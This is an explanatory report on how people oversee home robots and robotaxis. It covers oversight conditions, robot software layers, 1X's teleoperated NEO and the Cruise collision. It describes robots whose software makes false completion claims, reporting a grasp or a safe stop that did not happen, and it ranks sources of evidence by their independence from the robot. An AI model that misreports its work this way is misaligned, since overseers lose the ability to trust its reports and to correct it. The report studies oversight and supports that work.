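# Overseeing home and service robots: who watches them, and how far anyone can check what they do

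## What overseeing a robot involves

A service robot does useful work for people or equipment in a home or workplace. Examples in the draft vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) include cleaning, carrying items, physical support and cooking. The vocabulary defines a robot's autonomy as the extent to which the robot performs its tasks based on its current state and sensing, without human intervention.

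Autonomous robots still need supervision. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines human oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with the authority to influence what the system does. In a factory, that person often stands a few metres from the robot. A home robot may work while its owner is out or asleep, or while an employee of its maker watches from another country. Much of what the owner or employee knows about the robot then comes from its own sensors, logs and messages.

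### Who is watching, and what they can stop

ISO reserves the word "operator" for a person designated to change the robot's settings and to start, monitor and stop it. Households rarely designate anyone, so the word has to stretch: an operator is whoever supervises the robot while it is in use, whether owner, care worker or company employee. Some operators are far away. A teleoperator controls the robot's movements directly from a distance. A remote assistant gives advice to a robot that keeps control of its own movements. A fleet company runs many robots at once and relies on telemetry, the data on its own state that each robot sends to a distant server. Products differ, but the usual division looks like this:

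| Who | What they can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The robot itself when at home; otherwise the app and its messages | A task, by voice or app; the whole robot, if a stop button is within reach |
| Other people in the home | The robot's body and its lights | The robot, if they know where the button is |
| Teleoperator | The view from the robot's cameras | Any movement, for as long as the connection holds |
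| Remote assistant | Images and status from a robot in difficulty | The current plan, by advising a different one |
| Fleet company | Telemetry and alerts from many robots | Any robot in the fleet, by remote command |
| Manufacturer | Telemetry, logs and the software's design | Whole functions, by changing the software |

A single product can fit several rows of the table. One example is NEO, a home humanoid from the American company 1X. A 1X employee can drive it through an unfamiliar chore once the owner has booked a session and given them access, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The owner can also control it from anywhere with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

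Guests and children have the least information about what a robot is doing. They have no app, and the robot's lights help only people who know the color code. On one of its wheeled robots, for example, Clearpath Robotics uses green for remote control and blue for autonomous driving. The manufacturer has the most control. ISO distinguishes the task program, which defines a particular job, from the control program, which defines what the robot can do and which usually only the manufacturer can modify after installation.

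In practice, the distinction between teleoperator and remote assistant is unclear. Avidbots' *Feature highlight* advertises "remote assistance" for a commercial floor cleaner, in which staff access the machine remotely when a problem occurs and get it working again. They could be steering the robot or advising it. The customer can look up where the robot is in its cleaning plan, what it has cleaned and where it will go next, presumably all from the robot's own records.

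Stopping a robot is also more complicated than the table suggests. Fourier's *After Operation Completion*, a page from a humanoid robot's manual, distinguishes a "Stand" button, which pauses the robot on its feet, from an emergency stop for abnormal movement, electrical faults or an imminent fall. Avular's *Emergency stop controller* describes a button that cuts all power to a wheeled robot's motors, and warns that the sudden halt can tip the robot over if it carries a top-heavy load. The University of Hertfordshire's *Releasing the emergency stop* tells users of a research robot to clear the surroundings before releasing the stop, because the robot may still have its old navigation goal and set off for it at once.

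*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that no response is safe in every situation. Even an immediate stop can cause harm when a robot is balancing, supporting a load or touching someone. A person who can press the stop button therefore still has to know what the robot is doing.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk. On their account a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

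- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to decide. This includes what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would bring about.
- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference. A broken stop button gives none, however reassuring it looks.
- Self-control: the person can choose any of the available courses of action and follow through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that attention drifts, such as watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles on an uneventful day.
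- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

The first three, they argue, together amount to moral responsibility. An owner whose app showed a finished task, and who had no other way of knowing that a pan was still on the stove, would not on this view be morally responsible for the fire. (They warn against reading the definition as a legal one, though they do compare it with the European Union's AI Act, which demands human oversight of high-risk systems.)

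Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much a supervisor needs to know, since the answer differs between a factory arm and a university admissions program. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) narrows the question by separating what supervisors do. One may authorise a sequence of actions in advance, another may monitor it as it runs, and a third may step in only when something goes wrong. Each needs different information and has a different amount of time to respond. Where physical events happen faster than people can react, the machine's own protective functions have to act without waiting for anyone to diagnose the problem.

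The conditions also affect one another. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on drone oversight, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and they saw a weaker link between themselves and the drone's crash. The experiment measured how knowledgeable people felt, which may differ from what they knew. Even so, the result is evidence against treating a human in the loop as a safeguard in itself. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), Zhu and Cai similarly decline to count the availability of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

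*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) applies the same four conditions to the design of oversight jobs, and suggests that motivating, satisfying work makes good intentions more likely. That advice suits paid staff better than households. Epistemic access is the condition most often in doubt in the cases that follow.

### The layers of a robot and their internal states

What a robot "knows" or "registers" is spread across several programs. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a research roadmap from the group Grid Robotics, describes an architecture in which commands flow down from a planner to the motors and evidence flows back up, so "internal state" means something different at each level.

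Motor control is the lowest layer. It receives targets, such as an angle for the elbow or a width for the gripper, and drives the motors towards them, typically 50 to 1,000 times a second. Its internal state consists of physical quantities (joint positions, speeds, forces and contact), and engineers know what each number stands for and its unit. A robot's sensing of its own body is called proprioception, after the human sense of where one's limbs are.

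Exteroception is the sensing of the world outside the body, chiefly by camera. Perception software turns the images into estimates, such as that a patch of pixels is a cup and that the cup is on the second shelf. The resulting internal state is a list of objects and places, or a map. A person can read it, but each entry is an estimate made at a particular time, and it can become wrong without any warning when somebody moves the cup.

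A learned policy then produces the movements. In many recent robots, this policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the cup" into movements. Its internal state is a large set of numbers it computes between image and movement, and no engineer assigned a meaning to any of them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *PhyAgentOS* that when such a model fails, the operator gets few clues as to whether it misperceived the scene, generalised badly from its training or ran into trouble during the movement.

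At the top there is often a language model, which interprets requests, picks the next step and talks to people. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* describes one in NEO that takes spoken requests for chores. Part of a language model's internal state is ordinary text (the request, the plan so far, notes in memory, messages returned by other programs) and part is again unlabelled numbers. The text is the easiest thing in the robot to read, but it is far removed from the commands that drive the motors. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* stresses that the software around the model must distinguish a past event (the cup was grasped) from a present state (the cup is still in the hand).

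That distance grows when the model is much slower than the robot's motor controllers. In one test that the roadmap cites, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, took 18.56 seconds per call when it issued a robot's actions directly. Even a slow motor controller would have updated more than 900 times in that interval. Such a model's description of the scene is only as current as the last image it received.

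Not all robots keep the layers separate. In Helix, from the company Figure, and in NVIDIA's GR00T N1, the upper part sends the lower part numbers rather than a readable instruction, so someone monitoring what passes between them cannot tell what the upper part decided. Another model, π0.5, writes out a subtask before it generates the movement, so an engineer can at least compare the subtask with what the arm then does.

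### Sources of evidence

An overseer who wants to know what a robot did has six places to look. They differ in how much of the robot's own system stands between the event and the evidence. In order, from the most independent to the least:

1. A person in the room, who can look at the shelf. People glance away, though, and for much of a home robot's working day there may be nobody to look.
2. A separate sensor, such as a fixed camera or a switch on a cupboard door. It loses some of its independence if its recordings go to a server that the robot's maker controls.
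3. The robot's camera. A human can judge the picture without relying on the robot's interpretation of it, but the robot's movements determine where the camera points, and its software determines which images survive.
4. The robot's body sensors. These can be precise about joints and forces, and they give almost no information about anything the robot is not touching.
5. The robot's log, the file of events that its software writes as it runs. It holds what the programmers chose to record, under the names they chose. An entry that reads "grasp succeeded" may mean only that the gripper finished closing.
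6. The robot's words, in speech or in an app. They depend on whichever images and log entries reached the language model, and the model can also produce a sentence that none of them supports.

Only the person and the separate sensor supply strictly independent evidence, meaning evidence that the robot's system did not produce and cannot alter. The robot's log entries, sentences and status lights are self-reports. Zhu and Cai make a similar distinction for AI agents generally, calling an outcome verifiable when it can be checked against evidence outside the model's own narrative.

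A source's independence is separate from its accuracy. A bystander is a poor judge of how hard a robot's arm pressed on someone's wrist, while a force sensor in the arm may measure it very well. Ranking sources by independence matters most when they disagree or when a single fault could have corrupted several of them.

### A gripper that closes on air

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a robot that has been told to grasp a cup. Its gripper closes on nothing, but every layer of the system signals success. The controller for the vision-language-action (VLA) model records that the arm completed its trajectory within tolerance. The robot's observations match the output of its world model, a network that predicts what the robot should observe next. The planner reports that all its calls to other programs returned without error.

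The controller's message may be correct, since the arm did follow its path. The planner's message may be correct too, since no program crashed. But no component was set up to check where the cup was. If the robot then reports that it has picked up the cup, it makes a completion claim, a self-report that a task is finished. This claim is a false success, an error whose frequency researchers have begun to measure.

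*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* separates four questions about whether a robot succeeded: whether its software accepted the request, whether execution has ended, whether there is evidence that the intended physical effect holds, and whether that effect satisfies what the user wanted. For the empty gripper, the answer is yes to the first two and no to the last two, but the software checked only the first two. In the roadmap's version of the example, the grasping program reports success, but the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The planner determines that the cup's handle had hidden the grasp point, and looks from another side before trying again. Sensing the position of the fingers might also have revealed the error, because fingers that close completely are probably not holding a cup. That test would be unreliable for a sheet of paper, which fully closed fingers could still be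 holding.

A software agent that changes a delivery address in a database sends a request through a defined interface. As Zhu and Cai describe such calls, the service can check who is asking, validate the request, record it and return the resulting state. The agent, or anyone with access, can then confirm the change by reading the entry, because the entry is itself the outcome. When a robot handles a cup, however, a person or camera has to view the cup from an angle that the gripper does not block, and the cup may still slip a second later.

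Repeating an action is also riskier with a robot. A programmer can write a database update so that running it twice does no harm, but a robot that loses contact while pouring a glass of water and then starts again may spill water on the table. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* therefore says that a timeout is not evidence that an action didn't happen, and that the software should look again before any retry.

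Digital checks are strong when a task begins and ends inside the computer, although software tests can be faulty. A database entry about something in the world needs the same outside confirmation as a robot's log, because an entry that reads "parcel delivered" can be valid in the database even when the doorstep is empty.

A person in the kitchen would have noticed at once that the gripper was empty. A teleoperator probably would have too, unless the robot's hand hid the cup from the camera. A remote assistant who waits for calls for help would not have looked, because software that registers success does not request it. The fleet company and the manufacturer would have a record of a completed task, and the owner, at work, would have a phone message saying the task was done.

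## 1X's NEO: a home robot supervised by its maker's staff

NEO is 1.68 metres tall, weighs about 30 kilograms and wears a knitted suit over a soft body. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 to buy the robot or $499 a month to rent it. The company's launch statement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), promised early owners a robot that would open the door to guests, fetch things and turn off the lights from its first day. (Bernt Børnich is 1X's founder and chief executive.) 1X employees drive the robot through unfamiliar chores in booked sessions. The company calls these employees "Experts" and the sessions "Expert Mode".

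1X's staff supervise NEO only part of the time. According to the product page, *NEO Home Robot*, the robot works autonomously by default and Experts come in at scheduled times. An owner can leave a list of chores and go out while NEO does them. During that time the owner is the operator and can monitor the robot through a phone app, but may well not be looking. By 1X's figures, NEO can lift 68 kilograms and move its hands at up to 8 metres a second, so an unwatched mistake could do more harm than leaving a chore undone.

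### Orders, production and deliveries

1X (2026) announced on 30 April that it had sold out its first year of production, more than 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch. Under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), however, a customer's $200 deposit secures only a place on a waitlist. The customer can cancel for a full refund until 14 days after 1X sends an invitation to buy. 1X can also cancel for any reason, and it makes no commitment about when it will send the invitation. The 10,000 figure therefore measures interest rather than completed sales, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those people will pay the remaining $19,800.

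The same announcement marked the start of full-scale production at a factory in Hayward, California. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), a longer account from the same day, is inconsistent about volume. One passage states that the company can make up to 10,000 robots a year, and another that it is still ramping up to that number. The first robots off the line went to 1X's research lab and to a home-testing program for its employees.

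Delivery dates have become vaguer. At launch, the $20,000 price included priority delivery in 2026. By April, Børnich was telling customers, "Some of you will get your NEO this year, some will get them later." In a Polish report from July, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) still expected the first robots to be in American homes at the end of the year, and OODA Loop's *1X NEO* gives the same plan. Customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027. None of these accounts describes a robot in a paying customer's home, and it is unclear whether 1X has delivered one since July.

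Most of the public evidence about living with NEO comes from 1X itself or from short press visits. The households in the testing program work for 1X, which also supervises the robot, and they presumably know what its lights mean and whom to call. A visitor without that knowledge, such as a grandparent, would test the safeguards harder.

### A session with an Expert

The owner books a session by choosing a time and a chore. 1X's example, according to SMARTmania, is getting the house ready for dinner guests, which takes many interdependent steps. At the booked time, the owner lets the Expert connect by voice command or on the phone. The Expert works for 1X in the United States and, according to SMARTmania, can't connect at will.

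Ynetnews' *NEO* describes a slightly different arrangement, in which the owner uses the app to set windows of time when 1X's operators may take control. If setting a window from two to four in the afternoon is enough, an Expert could connect at any point in those two hours, when the owner may have forgotten about it or be getting dressed. An owner who has to admit the Expert would instead decide at the moment the camera feed opens. Both descriptions might be true of different versions of the software.

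When the Expert connects, the lighted rings in place of NEO's ears change colour. The Expert puts on a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at roughly an adult's eye height. The Expert's movements steer the robot. 1X promises to blur people in the picture, and the owner can mark places where the robot must not go, such as a bedroom or bathroom.

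NEO does chores slowly. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* watched it work under the control of a person in a headset. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her report that the robot took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher. SMARTmania adds that it took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge.

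1X also uses each session to train the AI model that all NEO robots run on, so that the robot should need less help with a similar job next time. Homes are especially valuable for training because each has different objects in different places, and people keep moving them. To train on a session, 1X has to keep some record of it, at least for a while, and that record could include camera images of the home along with the movements the Expert made.

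Sources differ on whether an owner can refuse. According to SMARTmania, sharing data is optional and the robot works without it, although Børnich speaks of a kind of social contract in which 2026 buyers supply data from their homes. Ynetnews reports that the first buyers will have to agree to let employees see inside the home and control the robot, and quotes Børnich as saying, "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product." These claims are compatible if 1X treats live access and later training as separate permissions. An owner could then let an Expert look through the cameras to fold the laundry but forbid the company to train on the images. A buyer would want to know whether the app offers that choice.

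### What an owner can check

An owner can observe some of these safeguards directly, but every one of them depends at some point on 1X's software or staff.

| Safeguard | What the owner can check unaided | What the owner has to trust 1X for |
|---|---|---|
| Booking and admission | That a booked session starts when the owner allows it | That nobody connects at any other time |
| Coloured ear rings | That the colour changes during a booked session | That it changes in every session |
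| Blurred people | Nothing, without access to the Expert's view | That the blurring works, on everyone, in every frame |
| No-go zones | That the robot stays out, for as long as someone or something else is watching | That it stays out the rest of the time |
| Choice over data sharing | Nothing beyond the setting in the app | What 1X keeps, for how long, who views it and whether it trains on it |

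The ear rings seem to be the simplest safeguard, and an owner can check in two minutes that they change colour during a booked session. But this test can't show that they change colour every time, which is what an owner who suspects unannounced sessions needs to know. The robot's own software sets the colour, so if a fault or an intruder opened the video feed without permission, the rings might not change. According to 1X's product page, the rings also indicate battery level and attention, among other things.

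Laptop makers can reduce this problem by wiring the camera so that it has no power unless its indicator light is on. NEO's owner would learn very little from such a light, because the robot needs its cameras to find its way around and the light would be on all day. A better indicator would show whether video was leaving the robot. But the owner would have to be present to see it, and 1X sells NEO partly as a machine that does chores while everyone is out.

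An owner could monitor the robot's internet connection through a home router, which can show when a device is sending a lot of data, a rough sign of live video. But NEO has 5G as well as Wi-Fi, so low traffic on the router would not prove that the cameras were private, and switching the router off might not end a session. An ordinary camera from another company, placed on a bookshelf, would be more useful. It could record the colour of the rings and the robot's movements for comparison with the booking, though it would add another camera to the living room.

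Blurring is the hardest safeguard to assess from inside the home, and published descriptions of it differ. SMARTmania describes it as blurring people, The Robot Report as an ability to blur faces, and Ynetnews as blurring the faces of those who don't wish to appear. If only faces are blurred, the remote viewer can still see what people are wearing. If blurring happens only on request, a guest has to know that the robot has a remote viewer before they can ask for it. Privacy also depends on where the blurring happens. If NEO blurs the images before it sends them, 1X never receives the faces. If a server or the headset does it, the company has the original images, even though the Expert sees only the blurred ones. NEO has a powerful computer on board, so it may be able to blur the images itself, but an owner can't tell by looking at the robot which method 1X uses.

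Even perfect blurring leaves a lot visible. SMARTmania points out that it does not cover the dishes in the sink or the letters on the table. It also does not mask sound, and NEO has four microphones.

No-go zones are much easier to verify, because anyone can see where a robot is standing. A camera or a contact switch on the bedroom door could keep checking when the house is empty. The main weakness is that the robot's wide-angle camera can see through an open door from the hallway. Shutting the door blocks the view unless the robot can open it, and 1X promises that NEO will open doors from the first day. A lock would keep the door shut without relying on software.

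The zones also limit what NEO can clean. It won't enter a forbidden bathroom even when it is working alone, so the room goes uncleaned. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) gives cleaning the bathroom as an example of a job complicated enough to need a 1X employee, so the owner has to choose between keeping the employee out and having NEO clean the room.

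It is also unclear whose consent counts. The owner books the session, admits the Expert and draws the no-go zones, but a child, a cleaner or a friend whom NEO may have let in does none of these things.

### Who is responsible if something goes wrong

Suppose NEO had fallen on a child when it lost its balance at the dishwasher. A human Expert was moving the arms, but NEO's software was presumably keeping the robot upright, since a headset conveys little about the weight on the robot's feet. To find out whether the Expert had reached too far or the software had reacted too late, an investigator would need the Expert's commands, the robot's joint readings and the exact time of each. 1X would probably hold all of that evidence. Stern, an independent witness, was in the room and saw the wobble, but could not have known its cause.

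The documents that customers accepted in October 2025 do not divide responsibility between the owner and the company. 1X's Pre-Order Terms contain nothing about autonomous work or Expert sessions. They restrict the robot to personal, domestic use and limit 1X's total liability to the amount of the deposit ($200), as far as the law allows. These terms mainly concern a place in a queue, so the limit is not necessarily 1X's final position on injuries. Buyers will have to accept separate Terms of Sale at purchase, and those could include a clause on Expert sessions. Without one, general American law would govern a dispute over an accident.

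In the pre-order terms, 1X also describes all product information on its site as a "general illustration" and declines to warrant that any product will match it. Under those terms alone, customers have no contractual guarantee of advertised safeguards such as blurred faces. Consumer law may give advertisements some force, but the Terms of Sale would be a much better place for such a commitment.

1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025), dated the day before the launch, is for a website and covers names, e-mail addresses, payment details, cookies and the pages a visitor clicks on. It does not mention the robot's cameras and microphones, Expert sessions, recordings or the training of AI models. It sets no fixed period for keeping data. 1X states that it does not knowingly collect personal information from children, which is much harder to promise for a camera at adult eye height in a family kitchen than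 for a website that sells a $20,000 appliance.

This is less damning than it sounds, because 1X had no robots in customers' homes in October 2025 and will presumably add a policy covering them before it delivers any. Still, customers had to confirm when they ordered that they had read and accepted the existing policy, and they could not have learned from it what they would be agreeing to once the robot arrived. Depending on where they live, they may have a right to see the data 1X holds about them. If that right covered session recordings, owners could see for the first time what an Expert sees, though they would still depend on 1X to provide a complete copy.

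### Demonstrations and the meaning of "autonomous"

In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids poured drinks and chatted with guests at a company event. Remote operators controlled part of what the robots did, according to SMARTmania, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, did not mention this on stage. Tesla's staff knew which gestures and replies came from a person, but guests had no obvious way to tell.

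If a remote operator can make a robot pour a drink, its hands are good enough to hold the bottle and the connection is fast enough to steer them. But this is no evidence that the robot's software could find the glass. Viewers who don't know about the operator will credit the software with the operator's judgement, and may then trust the robot with tasks it has never done alone.

1X was more open. It did not hide the human operator from Stern, and its launch statement mentions Experts. Yet Gizmodo's *Neo wants to usher in the era of robotics slop* treats her report that a person was controlling NEO as a "major revelation". By then, the launch video had drawn nearly 30 million views by X's count. Merritt notes that the robot performed none of the tasks in Stern's test autonomously. Many people who watched the launch had evidently not understood that a person might be controlling the robot.

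1X's own wording helps explain why. In the launch statement, Jang and colleagues list folding laundry among the chores NEO takes on at the press of a button or a spoken command. The product page illustrates Expert Mode with the single word "Laundry". A buyer could reasonably expect a robot that folds shirts by itself after reading the first, and a person in a headset after reading the second. SMARTmania reports that for early owners NEO will manage only basic tasks alone, with cooking blocked altogether, and Mielnik writes that operators will steer it at first. Either account is hard to reconcile with a robot that is "autonomous by default" unless the default covers only a few chores.

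1X's verbs also understate the Expert's control. The company says an Expert will "guide" NEO or "remotely supervise its actions", which sounds like remote assistance. The Robot Report uses the more accurate word, "teleoperator". If NEO folds a shirt under direct control, the result is evidence of the Expert's skill, and the owner would be unwise to rely on it when deciding whether to let NEO fold the next one alone. A useful app would show whether NEO or an Expert did each completed chore, and for how much of the time.

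### The arguments over remote supervision

The best argument for 1X is that it asks the owner's permission first. The owner knows that employees may see the home, chooses when, and gets a chore done that the robot could not do alone. Households already let in cleaners and repair workers, often giving them a key. An Expert can't steal anything, and a booked session is limited in time. *Teleop, not autonomy, is the path for 1X’s NEO humanoid* (Crowe, 2025) cites a similar argument from Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the robotaxi company Cruise and now runs a home-robot start-up. Vogt observes that people accepted the privacy trade-offs of Airbnb and Uber more readily than one might have expected, because the services were cheap and convenient.

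The comparison with a cleaner is weaker than it appears, because a household can see its cleaner and knows their name, and the cleaner leaves with only memories. An Expert sees the home through a camera whose images can go into a training set, and the household may never learn who was looking. Gizmodo objects that buyers pay $20,000 to invite a stranger into their home. In an informal reader poll reported in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 340 people called the idea awful and a total breach of privacy, while 48 were happy to have NEO train in their home. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure but liked the thought of a robot housekeeper. Readers who answer such polls are not a sample of likely buyers, so the figures mainly suggest that people can be interested in the robot without consenting to its training in their home.

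Unlike the other critics, Crowe wants more teleoperation. As of November 2025, he had not seen a humanoid complete any household chore from start to finish. For laundry, that would mean emptying the pockets, treating stains, sorting, washing, drying, folding and putting the clothes away. He thinks 1X should openly sell NEO as a robot that remote workers control in homes, hotels and care facilities for older people, and earn money from their work long before the software is ready. The company would then have to be upfront about when a person is in control.

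That proposal would make the labour visible. The marketing presents the person who folds the shirt as part of the robot's education, and the title "Expert" gives little idea that the job includes housework. Crowe also wants 1X to keep its operators anonymous, with good reason, because they would be working inside the homes of strangers who might harass them. But anonymity makes it harder for an owner to complain about a particular operator or notice that the same one keeps coming back. Attaching a pseudonym or staff number to each session would go some way towards meeting the needs of both operators and owners.

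Tau Robotics, a company in San Francisco, has its technicians supervise every cleaning visit, so its customers don't need a coloured light to tell them that a person is involved. But they don't get what NEO's buyers hope for, a machine that works in the home with nobody from the company watching. Constant supervision has a clear safety advantage, because someone whose job is to watch may catch a spill or a fall while it is happening. NEO's owner gets that only in booked sessions. The rest of the time, the robot does chores that 1X has judged it able to do alone.

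1X's reply to much of this is that NEO will need less human help over time. In a press release about its World Model, a system built around a video model, 1X argues that human operators collect training data too slowly, and that NEO can now improve from data it collects itself. The company also has a strong financial motive to reduce human help. If 10,000 owners each booked one hour a week, and an Expert could drive only one robot at a time, 1X would need about 250 Experts working 40-hour weeks with no breaks between sessions. 1X hopes to be making 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, and each year's output at that rate would require about 2,500 more.

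Even with fewer Experts, NEO would still need to record what happens in the home, because it learns from its own experience. It could do so at any time of day, including when nobody has booked a session and the rings show their ordinary colour. The privacy worry would then shift from the stranger in the headset to the data 1X keeps. 1X could let outsiders check its progress towards autonomy by publishing, each month, the hours of Expert time per robot and the share of chores NEO finished without an Expert.

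## Robotaxis: the Cruise collision and the work of remote staff

Robotaxis are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Their remote supervision is better documented publicly than that of any other service robot, largely because strangers film them, American regulators require written reports of their crashes, and legislators question their makers about the staff who help the cars remotely. After a robotaxi dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023, investigators could reconstruct what its software had registered to a fraction of a second, and what many of the company's employees had known to the minute.

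The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary whose chief executive was then Kyle Vogt. Cruise no longer operates robotaxis, so the technical details of the case are of little help in understanding the cars on the road today. The main source is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator together with an engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But their clients were Cruise and General Motors, and they did not interview any regulators, so their report is better evidence of what Cruise's employees wrote to one another than of what officials saw.

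### What the car's software registered

At about 9.29 pm, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian stepped onto the crossing ahead against the signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour (35 km/h) without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which also hit her. The Nissan's driver fled.

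Exponent doubts that anyone could have prevented the second impact. To miss the woman, the car would have had to start braking 0.78 seconds before contact, roughly when she landed in its lane, but it started 0.25 seconds before. A human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent does fault the software for not accounting for the possibility that the Nissan and the woman might collide, even though it had tracked both.

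The worse failure came afterwards. The table compares the events with how the software interpreted them, with times counted from the moment the car touched her.

| Seconds | What happened | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman | A car and a pedestrian, neither expected in its path |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer | Something occupying the road ahead |
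| 0 | Its front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) | A collision on its side |
| 1.8 | After a momentary stop, it drives on with her underneath | No acceptable stopping place yet |
| 3.8 | She resists the car's movement | A traction-control event |
| 5.8 | It is still dragging her | One wheel out of step with the others, so a malfunction |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest | The end of an immediate stop |

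The collision-detection program worked out where an impact had occurred from the positions of nearby objects just before it. By then the woman was lying on the road. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, picked up only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the program placed her beside the car. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact.

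The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. The software therefore rejected the spot, and the car moved forward about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles an hour. The software was wrong about both where the woman was and where the lane ended. Failing to recognise her as a person was not the cause. Exponent points out that after a collision the software treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian.

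The pedestrian's feet and lower legs were in view of the left-side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them, so the detection did not affect the car's movement. The car stopped because its proprioceptive sensors showed the left rear wheel turning at a different rate from the other three, which the software took for a fault. Without that fault signal, the car might have gone on for as much as 100 feet (30 metres) to find a stopping place. The software's diagnosis was wrong, and an engineer who read only the fault code would have looked for a bad sensor.

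### What remote staff and managers knew

Seconds after the impact, the car sent a three-second video with sound to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. Three minutes later it sent a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the dragging. When a colleague interviewed the remote staff about a week later, one remembered seeing the woman flung onto the car's hood and hearing the bumps. Another remembered that the car was already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned about these two only after Cruise had laid off much of its workforce in December. One declined to be interviewed and the other did not reply.

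Accounts conflict on whether anyone in Arizona was connected to the car while it was dragging the pedestrian. In messages transcribed in Luu's notes on the report, Cruise's chief operating officer wrote that the car had moved one or two car lengths before remote assistance connected. But Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, had found the movement in data from the first remote session, which suggests that the session was already open. Two weeks later, Cruise told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that remote assistance was connected at the time, but that its input came only after the final stop. Both statements can be true if someone could see images from the car but had not yet done anything.

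Remote staff probably could not have helped the woman. The car came to rest seven seconds after it set off again, which is hardly enough time for a person in another state to watch a clip, understand it and send a command. Remote staff were useful eight minutes after the collision, when one of them was talking through the car to first responders, who wanted it kept exactly where it was.

A contractor at the scene had better evidence than the staff in Arizona. He saw blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and he photographed the trail. Cruise had him bring his phone in rather than post the pictures on the usual channel, and he assumed this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached an internal database at 2.23 a.m. More than 100 employees opened the database over the following day, but it did not record who viewed which photograph.

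The best piece of evidence, a 45-second video from nine of the car's cameras, was ready at 2.14, but Cruise's system notified nobody until it had finished processing the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later. Meanwhile, Wood worked out from the remote-assistance data that the car had driven on, probably with the woman underneath, and posted this at 3.45 in a chat channel with 77 members. Colleagues discussed it at a 6.00 crisis meeting and a 6.45 meeting of senior leaders. More than 100 people had heard about the dragging before Cruise briefed any regulator.

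But some of the employees who gave the briefings did not know about the dragging. A vice-president who briefed the mayor's office that morning told the lawyers that she had not known about it and did not notice it in the video she helped present. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), some staff found out "on the fly" while watching the video with safety officials.

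### What regulators saw and heard

Cruise's leaders had spent the night trying to correct the first news stories, which blamed their car for the whole accident, partly because the fire department's statement left out the Nissan. The 14-second video proved those stories wrong. Cruise played reporters a slowed-down version that ended at the point of impact, and told them that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. The staff who drafted that claim did not know it was false. Senior members of the communications team knew by breakfast, but the team kept giving it to reporters well into the afternoon.

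On the same day, Cruise held video calls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, and with the DMV, which had issued Cruise's driverless permit. Cruise planned to play the full video on both calls and wait for questions. Wood played it from his home computer, over a connection that kept freezing or blanking the picture. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging on either call.

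NHTSA's officials asked whether remote assistance could tell that the pedestrian was trapped, and whether the sensors could. Wood answered yes to both. The answer about the sensors was only partly true, because the cameras recorded her legs but the driving software never tracked her after the impact. Someone on the call also remarked that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath, but nobody pointed out that the car had done so. Those present disagree about who made the remark first.

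What the DMV saw is still in dispute. Its officials remember a video that ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees on the call remember playing the full video, but one agrees with the DMV. A forensic examination of Wood's computer did not settle it. Quinn Emanuel concludes that Cruise probably played the full video and that the officials probably could not see the end of it. The lawyers add, rightly, that the dispute hardly matters because nobody told the DMV what had happened.

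That afternoon the video played without trouble for San Francisco's transport agency, police and fire department. Luu records that one official asked, "this car moves with the woman underneath it, is that what we are seeing?" Two of the four Cruise employees in the meeting were shocked, because they had not known this either. The full video has nine panes, and the lawyers identify one as showing the dragging. The video was good evidence only for a viewer who had a clear picture and was looking at the right pane.

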